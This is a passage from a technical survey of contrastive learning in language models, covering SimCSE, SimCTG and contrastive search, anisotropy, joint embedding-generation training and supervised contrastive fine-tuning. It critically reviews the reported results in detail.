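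### SimCSE: the same sentence twice

During training, transformers commonly use dropout, which sets a random share of internal values (10% by default) to zero on each pass. Encoding the same sentence twice therefore produces two slightly different vectors. *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) uses these two vectors as the positive pair and the other sentences in the batch as negatives. The loss is InfoNCE, as *SimCSE++* (2023) makes explicit, and the critic is cosine similarity divided by a temperature τ.

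Gao and colleagues started from pretrained BERT and RoBERTa encoders and trained them on one million Wikipedia sentences with τ = 0.05. They passed the first token's final hidden state through a small extra network before applying the loss, and discarded that network after training. By default, SimCSE uses only the contrastive loss, whereas InfoWord and InfoXLM combined it with word prediction.

The main test is semantic textual similarity. People rate how similar two sentences are, and the score is the rank correlation between their ratings and the model's cosine similarities, multiplied by 100. The table gives scores on the development set of one such test, STS-B, for different ways of making the positive pair.

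| Positive pair | STS-B score |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, 10% dropout (SimCSE) | 82.5 |
| Same sentence, 1% dropout | 72.6 |
| Same sentence, no dropout | 71.1 |
| Same sentence, 50% dropout | 71.0 |
| Same sentence, 10% dropout with identical masks | 43.6 |
| 10% of the text cropped | 77.8 |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| One word deleted | 75.9 |
| A sentence and the next one | 67.1 |

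Without dropout, the two vectors for a sentence are identical, so their similarity is always 1 and the loss can fall only by pushing negatives away. Gao and colleagues tracked the vectors during training and found that this version spread sentences out but also drove apart pairs that people had rated as similar. Using separate dropout masks prevented this. Editing the words worked less well than dropout, perhaps because a small edit can change the meaning. For example, deleting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, but the loss would still pull the two versions together.

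In SimCSE, batch size mattered little between 64 and 512, as long as the learning rate was tuned to match. The lower bound on mutual information from the contrastive loss is at most 6 bits with a batch of 64 and 9 bits with a batch of 512, while identifying one of a million equally likely sentences takes about 20 bits. Temperature mattered much more, with the supervised version scoring 86.2 at τ = 0.05 and 64.0 at τ = 1.

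### Entailments and contradictions

Supervised SimCSE takes its pairs from natural language inference datasets. For each premise, annotators wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. Given "A woman is playing the violin on stage", they might write "Someone is making music" as the entailment and "The stage is empty" as the contradiction. SimCSE uses the entailment as the positive and the contradiction as a hard negative. The denominator of the loss also includes the entailments and contradictions of every other premise in the batch, so each premise in a batch of N has 2N candidates. With these hand-written negatives, the loss no longer gives a bound on mutual information.

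SimCSE scored 84.9 on STS-B with entailment pairs as positives, and 86.2 when contradictions were added as hard negatives. Gao and colleagues also tried using contradictions as positives, which should teach the model to place contradictory sentences close together. This still scored 77.6, higher than using a copy of the sentence with a word deleted as the positive. Contradictions usually share a topic with their premise, so training on these pairs still separates sentences about different topics, and much of the score evidently depends on this coarse separation.

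Training on five million paraphrase pairs made by machine translation scored 78.7, which is worse than dropout. Gao and colleagues suggest word overlap as a likely reason. The paraphrases share 55% of their words, compared with 39% for entailment pairs, so the model can match paraphrases more easily from the words alone.

### Large gains in similarity, small gains in transfer

Gao and colleagues also tested transfer to seven classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment of a film review or the type of a question. They froze the sentence vectors and trained a logistic regression classifier on them. The table shows average scores for base-size models. For the rows with masked-word prediction, training also included BERT's original loss, weighted by λ = 0.1.

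| Model | Similarity (7 tests) | Transfer (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, averaged hidden states | 56.7 | 84.9 |
| BERT, unsupervised SimCSE | 76.3 | 85.8 |
| The same, with masked-word prediction | not reported | 86.6 |
| BERT, supervised SimCSE | 81.6 | 86.5 |
| The same, with masked-word prediction | not reported | 86.9 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.9 | 87.4 |

Unsupervised SimCSE raised the similarity score by nearly 20 points but the transfer score by less than one. Among the transfer tasks, accuracy rose from 69.5% to 74.4% on detecting paraphrases but fell from 92.8% to 89.8% on classifying questions. Sentence-BERT, which learns from inference data by classifying sentence pairs as entailed, neutral or contradictory, beat supervised SimCSE on transfer despite a much lower similarity score.

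The difference arises because the similarity tests use cosine similarity directly, so a direction shared by all sentence vectors distorts every score. A trained classifier can ignore such a direction and give more weight to the useful ones. InfoXLM showed the same pattern, with large gains in retrieval and small ones after fine-tuning.

Adding masked-word prediction to SimCSE's supervised training improved transfer slightly but lowered STS-B. With λ = 0.1, transfer on the development sets rose from 85.8 to 86.2, while STS-B fell from 86.2 to 85.7. With λ = 1, STS-B fell to 85.1 and transfer was no better than without the added loss. In the unsupervised RoBERTa model, the added loss raised transfer from 84.8 to 86.9. Gao and colleagues think it helps the encoder retain token-level knowledge. But they didn't train a version with masked-word prediction alone, so some of the gain may come from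 the additional training on word prediction.

The gain in similarity is too large to be seed noise. *MCSE* (2022) reports that a rerun of the unsupervised RoBERTa version of SimCSE averaged 76.8 with a spread of 0.5, close to the original 76.6. Gao and colleagues give no spread for the transfer results, where differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

### Is reduced anisotropy the reason?

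Gao and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that SimCSE reduces anisotropy. With very many negatives, and leaving out a constant, the loss approaches

−(1/τ) E[cos(h,h⁺)] + E[ log E[ exp(cos(h,h⁻)/τ) ] ]

where h is a sentence's vector, h⁺ its positive and h⁻ a random negative. The first term pulls positives together and the second pushes everything else apart. By Jensen's inequality, the second term is at least 1/τ times the average similarity over all pairs.

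The pairwise similarities of m sentence vectors of length 1 form an m × m matrix. Its eigenvalues describe how strongly the vectors concentrate along each direction, and they add up to m. In an anisotropic space, one eigenvalue is far larger than the rest. If all the similarities are positive, the sum of the matrix's entries is an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. From this, Gao and colleagues conclude that lowering the similarities evens out the eigenvalues.

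This bound is too loose to support the conclusion, because the diagonal entries alone add up to m and the largest eigenvalue can't exceed m. The largest row sum is a tighter bound that does support the conclusion. If every pair has similarity c, the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 + (m−1)c. For 1,000 sentences, lowering c from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces it from about 900 to about 101.

Measurements also support this conclusion, since SimCSE's vectors were more evenly spread than BERT's. But whitening, which rescales the finished vectors to even out their directions, spread them more evenly than SimCSE did. Whitened vectors scored 66.3 on similarity, ten points below unsupervised SimCSE, and did worse on transfer tasks. An even spread therefore doesn't fully explain SimCSE's results. The positive pairs also matter, because they keep similar sentences close while the others move apart.

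### SimCTG: a margin between tokens

SimCTG applies the idea to text generation. A model that always picks the most probable next word, known as greedy search, often falls into loops. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, attributed this to anisotropy. In the smallest GPT-2 model, they found cosine similarities above 0.95 between the final hidden states of tokens in the same sentence. For a text of n tokens with final hidden states h₁ to hₙ, they added this loss to ordinary next-word training, with a weight of 1:

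L_CL = 1/(n(n−1)) × Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} max{0, ρ − cos(hᵢ,hᵢ) + cos(hᵢ,hⱼ)}

A vector's similarity to itself is 1, so each term is max{0, cos(hᵢ,hⱼ) − (1−ρ)}. A pair therefore adds to the loss only when its similarity exceeds 1−ρ, where ρ is the margin. With the paper's preferred value of ρ = 0.5, a pair with similarity 0.95 adds 0.45 to the sum, and a pair with similarity 0.4 adds nothing.

In SimCTG's contrastive loss, the positive pair is a token and itself, which contributes no gradient, so the loss only pushes token representations apart. It provides no bound on mutual information. The negatives are all the other tokens in the text, including repeats of the same word, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that some of these tokens have similar meanings.

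They paired the loss with a new way of choosing words, contrastive search. At each step it takes the k most probable candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

(1−α) × p(v | context) − α × maxⱼ cos(h_v, hⱼ)

where h_v is the hidden state that candidate v would have, and hⱼ runs over the earlier tokens. The second term penalises candidates that resemble something already in the text.

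Su and colleagues fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, with and without the margin loss. They then measured the percentage of duplicate four-word sequences in the generated text. The figure for human text was 0.28%.

| Way of choosing words | Ordinary training | SimCTG |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 62.05% | 60.17% |
| Beam search (keeps several likely continuations) | 66.62% | 64.64% |
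| Nucleus sampling (draws at random from likely words) | 0.43% | 0.37% |
| Contrastive search (k = 8, α = 0.6) | 32.44% | 0.31% |

The margin loss reduced the average similarity between token representations from 0.86 to 0.18, but greedy search remained almost as repetitive as before. This is strong evidence that anisotropy is not the main cause of the loops. The large improvement came only with contrastive search, which uses cosine similarity to penalize candidate tokens. When all token representations are similar, every candidate receives nearly the same penalty and the method behaves like greedy search.

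Perplexity fell from 24.32 to 23.82, and the model's top guess for the next word was right 40.9% of the time, up from 39.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, but the loss improved perplexity at every margin tested from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated words, raised perplexity to 28.57.

### Most models did not need the extra training

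Su and colleagues' own tests on other models suggested that the benefit was specific to small GPT-2. Each cell in the table gives the result for ordinary training, then for SimCTG. Diversity combines the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are not repeats, and human text scores 0.95.

| Model | Similarity between tokens | Perplexity | Diversity with contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|
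| GPT-2 small | 0.86 → 0.18 | 24.32 → 23.82 | 0.24 → 0.95 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.20 → 0.17 | 16.57 → 16.53 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Small transformer with no pretraining | 0.22 → 0.19 | 26.60 → 26.55 | 0.90 → 0.91 |

Later in 2022, Su and Collier, who had both worked on SimCTG, measured isotropy in 38 models in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*. The models ranged from 117 million to 30 billion parameters and covered 16 languages. The isotropy score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the final hidden states of tokens in a text. English GPT-2 small scored 0.10 and GPT-2 medium 0.25. The other 36 models all scored above 0.5, including small GPT-2 models trained on other languages, so size and architecture can't fully explain the two low scores. Su and Collier leave the cause open. Earlier claims that models of this kind are anisotropic had relied on GPT-2 small.

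Su and Collier fine-tuned GPT-2 large with and without SimCTG's margin loss and generated text by contrastive search. Diversity was 92.2% with the loss and 92.5% without it. Human judges preferred the model trained without the loss in 28.2% of comparisons and the model trained with it in 26.9%, and had no preference in the rest. Su and Collier concluded that the extra training may be unnecessary when a model's final hidden states are already well spread. Contrastive search also worked well with an unmodified GPT-2 large, where judges preferred its text to that of nucleus sampling by 64.2% to 20.3%.

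### Anisotropy depends on which vectors are measured

Su and Collier's main result concerns the last layer, but hidden states in the middle layers of recent models can be much more similar to one another. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average similarities above 0.85 between random hidden states at mid-depth in every model of five families. In some layers of the OPT and Qwen3 models, the average was 0.99 or more. In four of the families, similarity fell sharply over the last two layers. OPT was among the well-spread models in Su and Collier's survey, so the same family can count as isotropic or extremely anisotropic depending on the layer.

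The choice of vector can matter just as much. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten unrelated sentences in Mamba, a model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. The sentences' average similarity was 0.9999 using the final summary and 0.453 using the averaged token outputs. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examines the vectors that six recent large models look up for each token before the first layer. GPT-OSS-120B's vectors were about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model.

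High anisotropy doesn't necessarily mean a worse model either. *Compression Hacking* (2025) compares four models and finds that those that compressed text better, meaning they predicted it better, were more anisotropic. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but we would expect the opposite if anisotropy were a general defect.

Training that separates sentence representations can still leave the tokens within each sentence highly similar, which is the problem SimCTG was designed to remove. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examines Llama models adapted to read in both directions. After supervised contrastive training, the representations of words from the same sentence became more alike in deeper layers. The same happened in a model with bidirectional attention but no contrastive training, so the contrastive loss may not be the cause.

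Anisotropy is therefore a good reason to add a contrastive loss only when the vectors to be compared by cosine similarity are crowded together. Subtracting the average vector takes less computation and can be tried first; *Kronecker Embeddings* does this before every comparison. A high average similarity alone is a poor predictor of whether the extra loss will improve other tasks.

### Turning text generators into embedding models

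Researchers now apply SimCSE's approach to large decoders, which generate text from left to right. *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) traces this work from SGPT, which adapted GPT-style models for search, through LLM2Vec, which added two-way attention, to the Qwen3 Embedding family. The positive pair is usually a query and a relevant document, and the embedding is the last token's hidden state or an average of the tokens' hidden states. These models are good at retrieval, but contrastive training alone can destroy their ability to generate text.

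Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, argue that the standard contrastive approach suppresses a model's capacity for reasoning and generation. They instead have the model write an explanation of each text, and use the similarity between the explanations' hidden states as a reward in reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 56.6 on MTEB, a broad embedding benchmark, compared with 54.3 for contrastive fine-tuning, and preserved the model's general abilities.

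A simpler solution is to keep the language-model loss alongside the contrastive loss. *Generative Representational Instruction Tuning* (2024) trains one model with both losses, using two-way attention for embeddings and left-to-right attention for generation. *GEM* (2026) combines the losses so that the model can still predict words. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) starts from a model already trained for embeddings and uses a joint loss to restore its ability to generate text.

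Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed breakdown in *ULME*. They insert four learned tokens between a query and its answer. One InfoNCE loss matches the hidden state of the first learned token with a relevant document, and another matches that of the last learned token with the average hidden state of the answer. An ordinary language-model loss trains the model to generate the answer. The table shows the results of removing each loss when training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. MTEB-lite is a ten-task subset of MTEB, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K tests arithmetic word problems.

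| Training | MTEB-lite | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Without the language-model loss | 61.0 | 61.8 | 74.2 |
| Without the query-document loss | 31.2 | 76.6 | 90.1 |
| Without the query-answer loss | 60.2 | 76.4 | 89.9 |

With the language-model loss in place, each contrastive loss improved embeddings, and removing either one changed the generation scores by only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 91.2 on GSM8K before fine-tuning, 78.6 after fine-tuning for generation alone, and 89.5 after joint training. Joint training therefore limited the damage from fine-tuning but added no new ability, although Liu and colleagues cite its lead over generation-only fine-tuning as evidence that embedding and generation reinforce each other. All of these results come from single runs.

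Joint training doesn't always help embeddings. In *Think Then Embed* (2025), adding a generation loss to the contrastive training of a 2-billion-parameter model for text and images lowered its embedding scores. The paper suggests two possible explanations, conflicting gradients and the last layer's specialization in word prediction. That model took its embedding from a token it also had to generate, whereas ULME uses separate tokens. When Liu and colleagues replaced ULME's separate tokens with the query's last token, the MTEB-lite score fell from 63.8 to 58.6 and the MMLU score from 76.5 to 74.5. Giving the contrastive loss its own hidden state may avoid part of the conflict.

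## Using class labels to choose positives in fine-tuning

Supervised SimCSE chose its positives using labels on pairs of sentences. Most labelled datasets assign each text to a class, such as positive or negative for a film review. Gunel, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning*, added a contrastive loss based on these classes to fine-tuning. The loss pulls together the representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. They reported large gains when labelled examples were scarce. But in their control experiment, two simpler changes produced much of the improvement, and later tests on smaller models found modest gains or none.

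### The supervised contrastive loss

In ordinary fine-tuning, the final hidden state of the first token represents the text, a linear layer turns it into class scores, and cross-entropy trains both. Gunel and colleagues rescale the same hidden state to length 1 and apply a second loss to it:

total loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × contrastive loss

For a text i with vector zᵢ, the contrastive loss is

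ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_{p∈P(i)} log ( exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(zᵢ·z_k/τ) )

Here P(i) is the set of other texts in the batch with the same label as text i, and k runs over every text in the batch except i. Since the vectors have length 1, their dot product is their cosine similarity.

Take a batch of four film reviews, two favourable (F1, F2) and two unfavourable (U1, U2).

| Anchor | Positive | Negatives |
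|---|---|---|
| F1 | F2 | U1, U2 |
| F2 | F1 | U1, U2 |
| U1 | U2 | F1, F2 |
| U2 | U1 | F1, F2 |

Suppose F1 has similarity 0.8 to F2, 0.3 to U1 and 0.1 to U2. At τ = 0.3 the three exponentials are 14.39, 2.72 and 1.40, so F2 has a share of 0.778 and the loss for F1 is 0.251. With more than one positive, each appears in the denominator, so raising the similarity of one lowers the shares of the others. The loss for an anchor with seven positives is therefore always at least log 7, or about 1.95.

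The best settings were usually τ = 0.3 and λ = 0.9. The published formula averages cross-entropy over the batch but sums the contrastive loss, so with batches of 16, λ = 0.9 gives the contrastive loss 144 times the weight of cross-entropy per text.

Gunel and colleagues justify the loss by analogy with how people learn from a few examples. Mutual information would be a weak argument for it, because two texts that have only their class in common share at most the information in the label, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. Cross-entropy already maximises a lower bound on the information between text and label, so any benefit must come from how the loss arranges the vectors.

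### Gains with 20, 100 and 1,000 labels

In their main experiments, Gunel and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large on three GLUE tasks. For each training-set size, they drew ten random training sets and kept the three that gave the best validation accuracy. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy across those three. The control replaces the contrastive loss with a second cross-entropy loss that keeps the rescaled vectors and the temperature but does not compare texts with each other.

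| Labels | Training | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cross-entropy | 85.9 ± 2.1 | 65.0 ± 2.0 | 39.3 ± 2.5 |
| 20 | With contrastive loss | 88.1 ± 3.3 | 75.7 ± 4.8 | 42.7 ± 4.6 |
| 20 | Control | 86.5 ± 2.2 | 75.1 ± 3.5 | 40.8 ± 3.7 |
| 100 | Cross-entropy | 91.1 ± 1.3 | 81.9 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 2.1 |
| 100 | With contrastive loss | 92.8 ± 1.3 | 82.5 ± 0.4 | 61.1 ± 3.0 |
| 100 | Control | 91.7 ± 0.5 | 81.7 ± 0.5 | 56.0 ± 4.0 |
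| 1,000 | Cross-entropy | 94.0 ± 0.6 | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 81.4 ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | With contrastive loss | 94.1 ± 0.5 | 89.8 ± 0.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 |
| 1,000 | Control | 94.0 ± 0.7 | 89.3 ± 1.0 | 81.2 ± 0.2 |

The gain shrinks quickly as the number of labeled examples grows. On QNLI it falls from 10.7 points with 20 examples to 0.6 with 100, and on SST-2 and MNLI it is almost zero with 1,000.

The control accounts for 10.1 points of the 10.7-point gain on QNLI, the paper's headline result, but for less of the gains elsewhere. With 100 labels, the control did worse than plain cross-entropy on QNLI and MNLI, while the contrastive loss did better, so comparing texts does seem to help at around that number of labels.

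Gunel and colleagues also discarded seven of the ten training sets, so these results are for favourable draws of training data. They used a validation set of about 500 labelled texts, 25 times the size of the smallest training set, to choose among 24 combinations of λ and τ. Someone with only 20 labels in total could not tune the method this way.

### Full training sets

With all the training data, Gunel and colleagues averaged accuracy over ten seeds. MRPC tests whether two sentences are paraphrases.

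| Task | Cross-entropy | With contrastive loss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.0 ± 0.4 | 96.3 ± 0.4 | 96.0 ± 0.4 |
| CoLA | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 86.1 ± 0.8 | 86.3 ± 0.4 |
| MRPC | 86.4 ± 2.4 | 89.5 ± 0.9 | 89.0 ± 1.0 |
| RTE | 85.5 ± 1.8 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.9 ± 1.0 |
| QNLI | 90.4 ± 0.8 | 93.9 ± 0.7 | 93.9 ± 0.8 |
| MNLI | 88.4 ± 1.0 | 88.6 ± 0.7 | 89.0 ± 1.0 |
| Average | 88.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 |

Only the gains on MRPC and QNLI were statistically significant, and the control reproduced nearly all of both.

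QNLI is an exception to the pattern of shrinking gains, with the improvement growing from 0.6 points at 1,000 labels to 3.5 at 105,000. The larger gain is probably due to a weak baseline. Cross-entropy accuracy rose by only 1.2 points between 1,000 labels and the full set, although the test sets differed slightly. Li and Zhu (2026), in *ACL*, reached 91.8 with cross-entropy on the smaller RoBERTa-base, using a slightly more elaborate classifier. Adding the contrastive loss to that stronger baseline improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

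Results with larger batches are better evidence that the contrastive term itself helps. Gunel and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on SST-2, CoLA, QNLI and MNLI with batches of 16, 64 and 256. The contrastive loss beat the control by an average of 0.35 points at batch size 16, 0.4 at 64 and 1.2 at 256. We would expect this if comparisons between texts help, because a larger batch allows more comparisons. The loss also slows training more as batches grow. At 256, it cut training speed from 2.46 updates per second to 1.54.

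### Noisy text and transfer

To test robustness, Gunel and colleagues took 100 labelled texts per task and added three paraphrases of each by translating it into German and back. The translation model's temperature controlled how garbled the paraphrases were. At the highest setting, a text about a chemical spill at an apartment complex was changed to describe a "blood positive substance" at a medical property.

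Averaged over four noise levels, the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 91.3% to 91.7% on SST-2, from 79.0% to 81.5% on QNLI and from 52.7% to 59.7% on MNLI. On MNLI it mostly prevented damage, since the noisy paraphrases lowered accuracy by 6.5 points with cross-entropy alone and by 1.4 points with the contrastive loss. Gunel and colleagues did not report their control for this experiment, so rescaling and temperature may again explain part of the difference. Random garbling is also a milder test than adversarial text, which an attacker alters to cause errors.

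The transfer experiment tests downstream generalisation most directly. It took models trained on all of SST-2 and fine-tuned them on 40 Amazon or Yelp reviews, using the contrastive loss in both stages or in neither. With the contrastive loss, mean accuracy rose from 87.4% to 90.3% on Amazon and from 90.8% to 91.2% on Yelp. The spread across training sets fell much more, from 6.4 to 0.6 points on Amazon and from 2.2 to 0.4 on Yelp. The contrastive loss may therefore have protected against unlucky training sets more than it improved typical performance. Both new tasks use the same two classes as SST-2, so the results don't show whether the hidden states would suit a task with different labels.

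### When a class is not one cluster

The contrastive loss pulls together all examples with the same label, but a class often has subtypes. For example, a shop's dataset may label messages about broken goods, late deliveries and rude staff all as "complaint". Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the loss on its own is lowest when every member of a class has the same vector, which is called class collapse. This does no harm if the task is only to recognise complaints, but a later task that sorts complaints by cause needs the differences that the loss has removed.

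Adding cross-entropy doesn't solve class collapse. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) relates class collapse to neural collapse, a similar effect that researchers first saw in networks trained with cross-entropy or squared error after training error reached zero.

One remedy is to add a self-supervised contrastive loss, in which the positives are two versions of the same item, as in unsupervised SimCSE. Lee and colleagues give this loss weight α and the supervised one weight 1 − α. For m classes with many examples each, they prove that the optimum avoids collapse only if

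α > m / ( m − 1 + exp( m / ((m−1)τ) ) )

With ten classes, avoiding collapse requires an α above 0.804 at a temperature of 0.9, but only above 0.549 at 0.5. A lower temperature helps because the two versions of an item must then be clearly closer to each other than to anything else.

In the image experiments, a network was trained on 100 classes and its frozen representations were tested on 11 other classification tasks. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone and 69.1% with the two losses weighted equally. Preserving differences within classes therefore added about one point, much less than the labels did. Collapse should reduce accuracy more when the new task divides the old classes into subtypes.

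*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) shows in a theoretical model that gradient descent on a supervised contrastive loss learns subclass features early in training and later unlearns them. If this also holds for language models, stopping training early could preserve some of these features.

The loss is also a poor fit for ordered classes. *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities* (Matsumura and Arase, 2026) applied it to six levels of reading difficulty, from A1 for beginners to C2. The loss treats A1 and A2 as if they were as different as A1 and C2. At least 97% of the model's predictions were within one level of the annotator's label, so almost all of the remaining difficulty was in telling neighbouring levels apart.

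### Wrong labels and missing partners

The noisy-text experiment garbled the inputs but left the labels unchanged. Wrong labels pose a different problem because they can affect the anchor, the positives and the negatives, as *Fine-Grained Classification with Noisy Labels* (2023) points out. If 10% of labels are wrong at random in a balanced two-class dataset, 18% of the positive pairs contain texts from different classes. Cross-entropy uses one label at a time, so only 10% of its training labels are wrong.

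Work on images treats sensitivity to wrong labels as a weakness of the supervised contrastive loss. *Is your noise correction noisy?* (2022) says the plain loss is harmful on noisy data and instead weights pairs by confidence in their labels. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) notes that few robust versions have theoretical guarantees. Gunel and colleagues' results therefore can't be taken as evidence that the loss is robust to mislabelled text.

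A small batch can also leave a text with no other text of its class. P(i) is then empty and the formula divides by zero, so the code has to skip that anchor. The text still serves as a negative for the others, so the loss pushes it away from them without pulling it towards any. In a batch of 16, this almost never happens with two equally common classes, but with fifteen such classes it happens to about 36% of texts.

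Texts from rare classes are the most likely to have no positive in their batch. In Matsumura and Arase's English dataset, one annotator assigned C2 to only 41 of 13,990 training sentences. By those labels, a C2 sentence has only about a 30% chance of sharing a random batch of 128 with another C2 sentence. Matsumura and Arase encode each text twice with different dropout, as SimCSE does, so that every text has at least one positive.

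The method raised macro-F1, an average that counts all levels equally, from 0.718 to 0.847 on this dataset, and by about 0.01 on two multilingual datasets. The large gain came almost entirely from A1 and C2, the rarest levels. But the method also gave extra weight to rare classes and hard examples when training the classifier, and the cross-entropy baseline did not, so the contrastive loss may account for little of the improvement.

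*Label Anchored Contrastive Learning for Language Understanding* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) avoids the problem by learning a vector for each class. A text's positive is the vector for its own class, and its negatives are the vectors for the other classes. This part of the method amounts to cross-entropy with rescaled vectors and a temperature, much like Gunel and colleagues' control. The full method, which adds two more losses, beat the original contrastive method on seven of eight tasks.

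### Later tests on smaller models

Zhang and colleagues also compared the original method with plain cross-entropy. So did Li and Zhu, and so did Moukafih, Ghogho and Smaili in *Supervised Contrastive Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022). Each table cell gives the score with cross-entropy alone, then with the contrastive loss added. Metrics and data splits vary, so scores are comparable only within a cell. QQP tests whether two questions are duplicates.

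| Task | Zhang and colleagues, BERT-base | Li and Zhu, BERT-base | Li and Zhu, RoBERTa-base | Moukafih and colleagues, RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.9 → 62.3 | 57.3 → 57.9 | 62.4 → 62.7 | 82.7 → 83.0 |
| MRPC | 85.6 → 88.1 | 89.6 → 88.7 | 90.6 → 90.7 | 88.2 → 87.6 |
| QNLI | 87.1 → 87.7 | 89.5 → 89.7 | 91.8 → 92.1 | 86.9 → 88.5 |
| RTE | 67.3 → 69.1 | 65.3 → 65.8 | 73.6 → 74.2 | 75.7 → 77.7 |
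| QQP | 82.2 → 82.5 | 88.7 → 88.5 | 90.3 → 89.5 | not tested |
| SST-2 | not tested | 92.8 → 92.1 | 93.7 → 93.6 | 93.1 → 93.5 |
| MNLI | not tested | 82.9 → 82.6 | 86.9 → 87.1 | 84.3 → 84.9 |

CoLA, QNLI and RTE improved in every column, by 0.2 to 1.9 points, while the other tasks showed both gains and losses. Li and Zhu found an average change close to zero for both models. In their five-seed test on RTE, the gain of 0.5 points was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.84 with the contrastive loss. None of these comparisons included the control, so even the consistent gains may come partly from rescaling and temperature. All three papers also propose rival methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune this one carefully.

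Moukafih and colleagues repeated the few-shot test with ten seeds and did not limit the results to the best training sets. With 20 labels, the contrastive loss changed accuracy from 59.7% to 60.3% on SST-2, where the standard deviation was over 5 points, and by less than a point on the other two tasks. The large QNLI gain did not reappear, but RoBERTa-base performed at chance on that task, so it may have been too weak for any loss to help. With 50 labels, the contrastive loss raised QNLI accuracy from 61.2% to 66.0%.

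One method splits the contrastive loss into two objectives, one that pulls examples of the same class together and one that pushes different classes apart. It combines them either with fixed weights or with an algorithm that adjusts the weights at each step to keep a chosen balance. The best balance favored pushing classes apart, 90% to 10%. With 20 labeled examples, fixed weights raised SST-2 accuracy to 72.1%, 12 points above cross-entropy. With full training sets, neither version clearly beat the original contrastive loss on average.

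Li and Zhu attribute their weak results to conflict between the losses. They measured angles of 75° to 105° between the two losses' gradients on RTE. They also got better results with λ around 0.01 or 0.02 than with larger values. Angles around 90° suggest that the losses are mostly unrelated, which fits the nearly perpendicular gradients that Veitsman and colleagues found for cross-lingual alignment.

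Gains may also be small because ordinary training has already grouped the classes. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), a supervised contrastive stage made no clear difference to an image model over three seeds. The contrastive loss started between 4.40 and 4.62, close to the minimum of 4.28 and well below the 5.34 for vectors with no class structure. Such grouping would also explain why the benefit in language models shrinks as labelled data grows.

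### Minimising conditional mutual information

Sivakaran and Yang (2025), in *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification*, also pull the hidden states of each class closer together, but their loss uses no negatives and instead reduces a mutual-information term. An earlier version for images used the output probabilities of the classes, which Sivakaran and Yang considered ineffective for language tasks with only two or three classes.

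They take the final hidden state h of BERT's first token and apply a softmax to its 768 numbers, giving a distribution f_x for each text x. Let Z be a coordinate drawn at random from f_x, and let g_y be the average of f_x over all texts with label y. The information that Z carries about which text it came from, once the label is known, is

I(X;Z | Y=y) = average of D(f_x ‖ g_y) over texts with label y

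Sivakaran and Yang average this over the classes, multiply it by λ and add it to the cross-entropy loss. The term is zero when all texts in a class have the same f_x. Minimising it therefore pulls each text towards its class average and encourages class collapse, and only the cross-entropy loss keeps different classes apart.

Sivakaran and Yang report gains over BERT-base on six of eight GLUE tasks, including a rise from 56.3 to 62.1 on CoLA and from 69.3 to 72.2 on RTE. The score on MNLI, the largest dataset, fell from 86.7 to 84.7. The comparison is weak because the baseline scores come from the paper on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, rather than a rerun with λ = 0. They also chose the best epoch on the same development data they used to report results, and took the median of three runs. Zhang and colleagues' plain BERT-base averaged 60.9 on CoLA, which suggests most of the 5.8-point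 gain on that task could come from the training set-up. On WNLI, a test of what a pronoun refers to, the gain of 4.2 points amounts to three more correct answers out of 71.

In a second experiment, Sivakaran and Yang maximised the same quantity in a large model, then used that model to train a smaller one, and again reported gains over published scores on six of eight tasks. Spreading out the large model's representations could help the smaller one for a separate reason. But we would also expect similar gains from opposite changes if both sets of gains came mainly from the tuning and the choice of epoch.

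## Mutual-information regularisers for adversarial robustness: InfoBERT and RIFT

Sivakaran and Yang lowered a mutual-information term in one experiment and raised it in another. InfoBERT (2020) does both in a single loss, and RIFT (2021) raises a term that depends on the class label. Both methods are meant to protect fine-tuned encoders from adversarial text, in which small wording changes alter a classifier's prediction without changing the meaning for a human reader.

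InfoBERT and RIFT both did better than their baselines in the original experiments. When other researchers attacked InfoBERT directly, it usually beat ordinary fine-tuning but often did no better than adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered examples. RIFT added one to three points to adversarial training that already used the attackers' list of synonyms.

### InfoBERT's two regularisers

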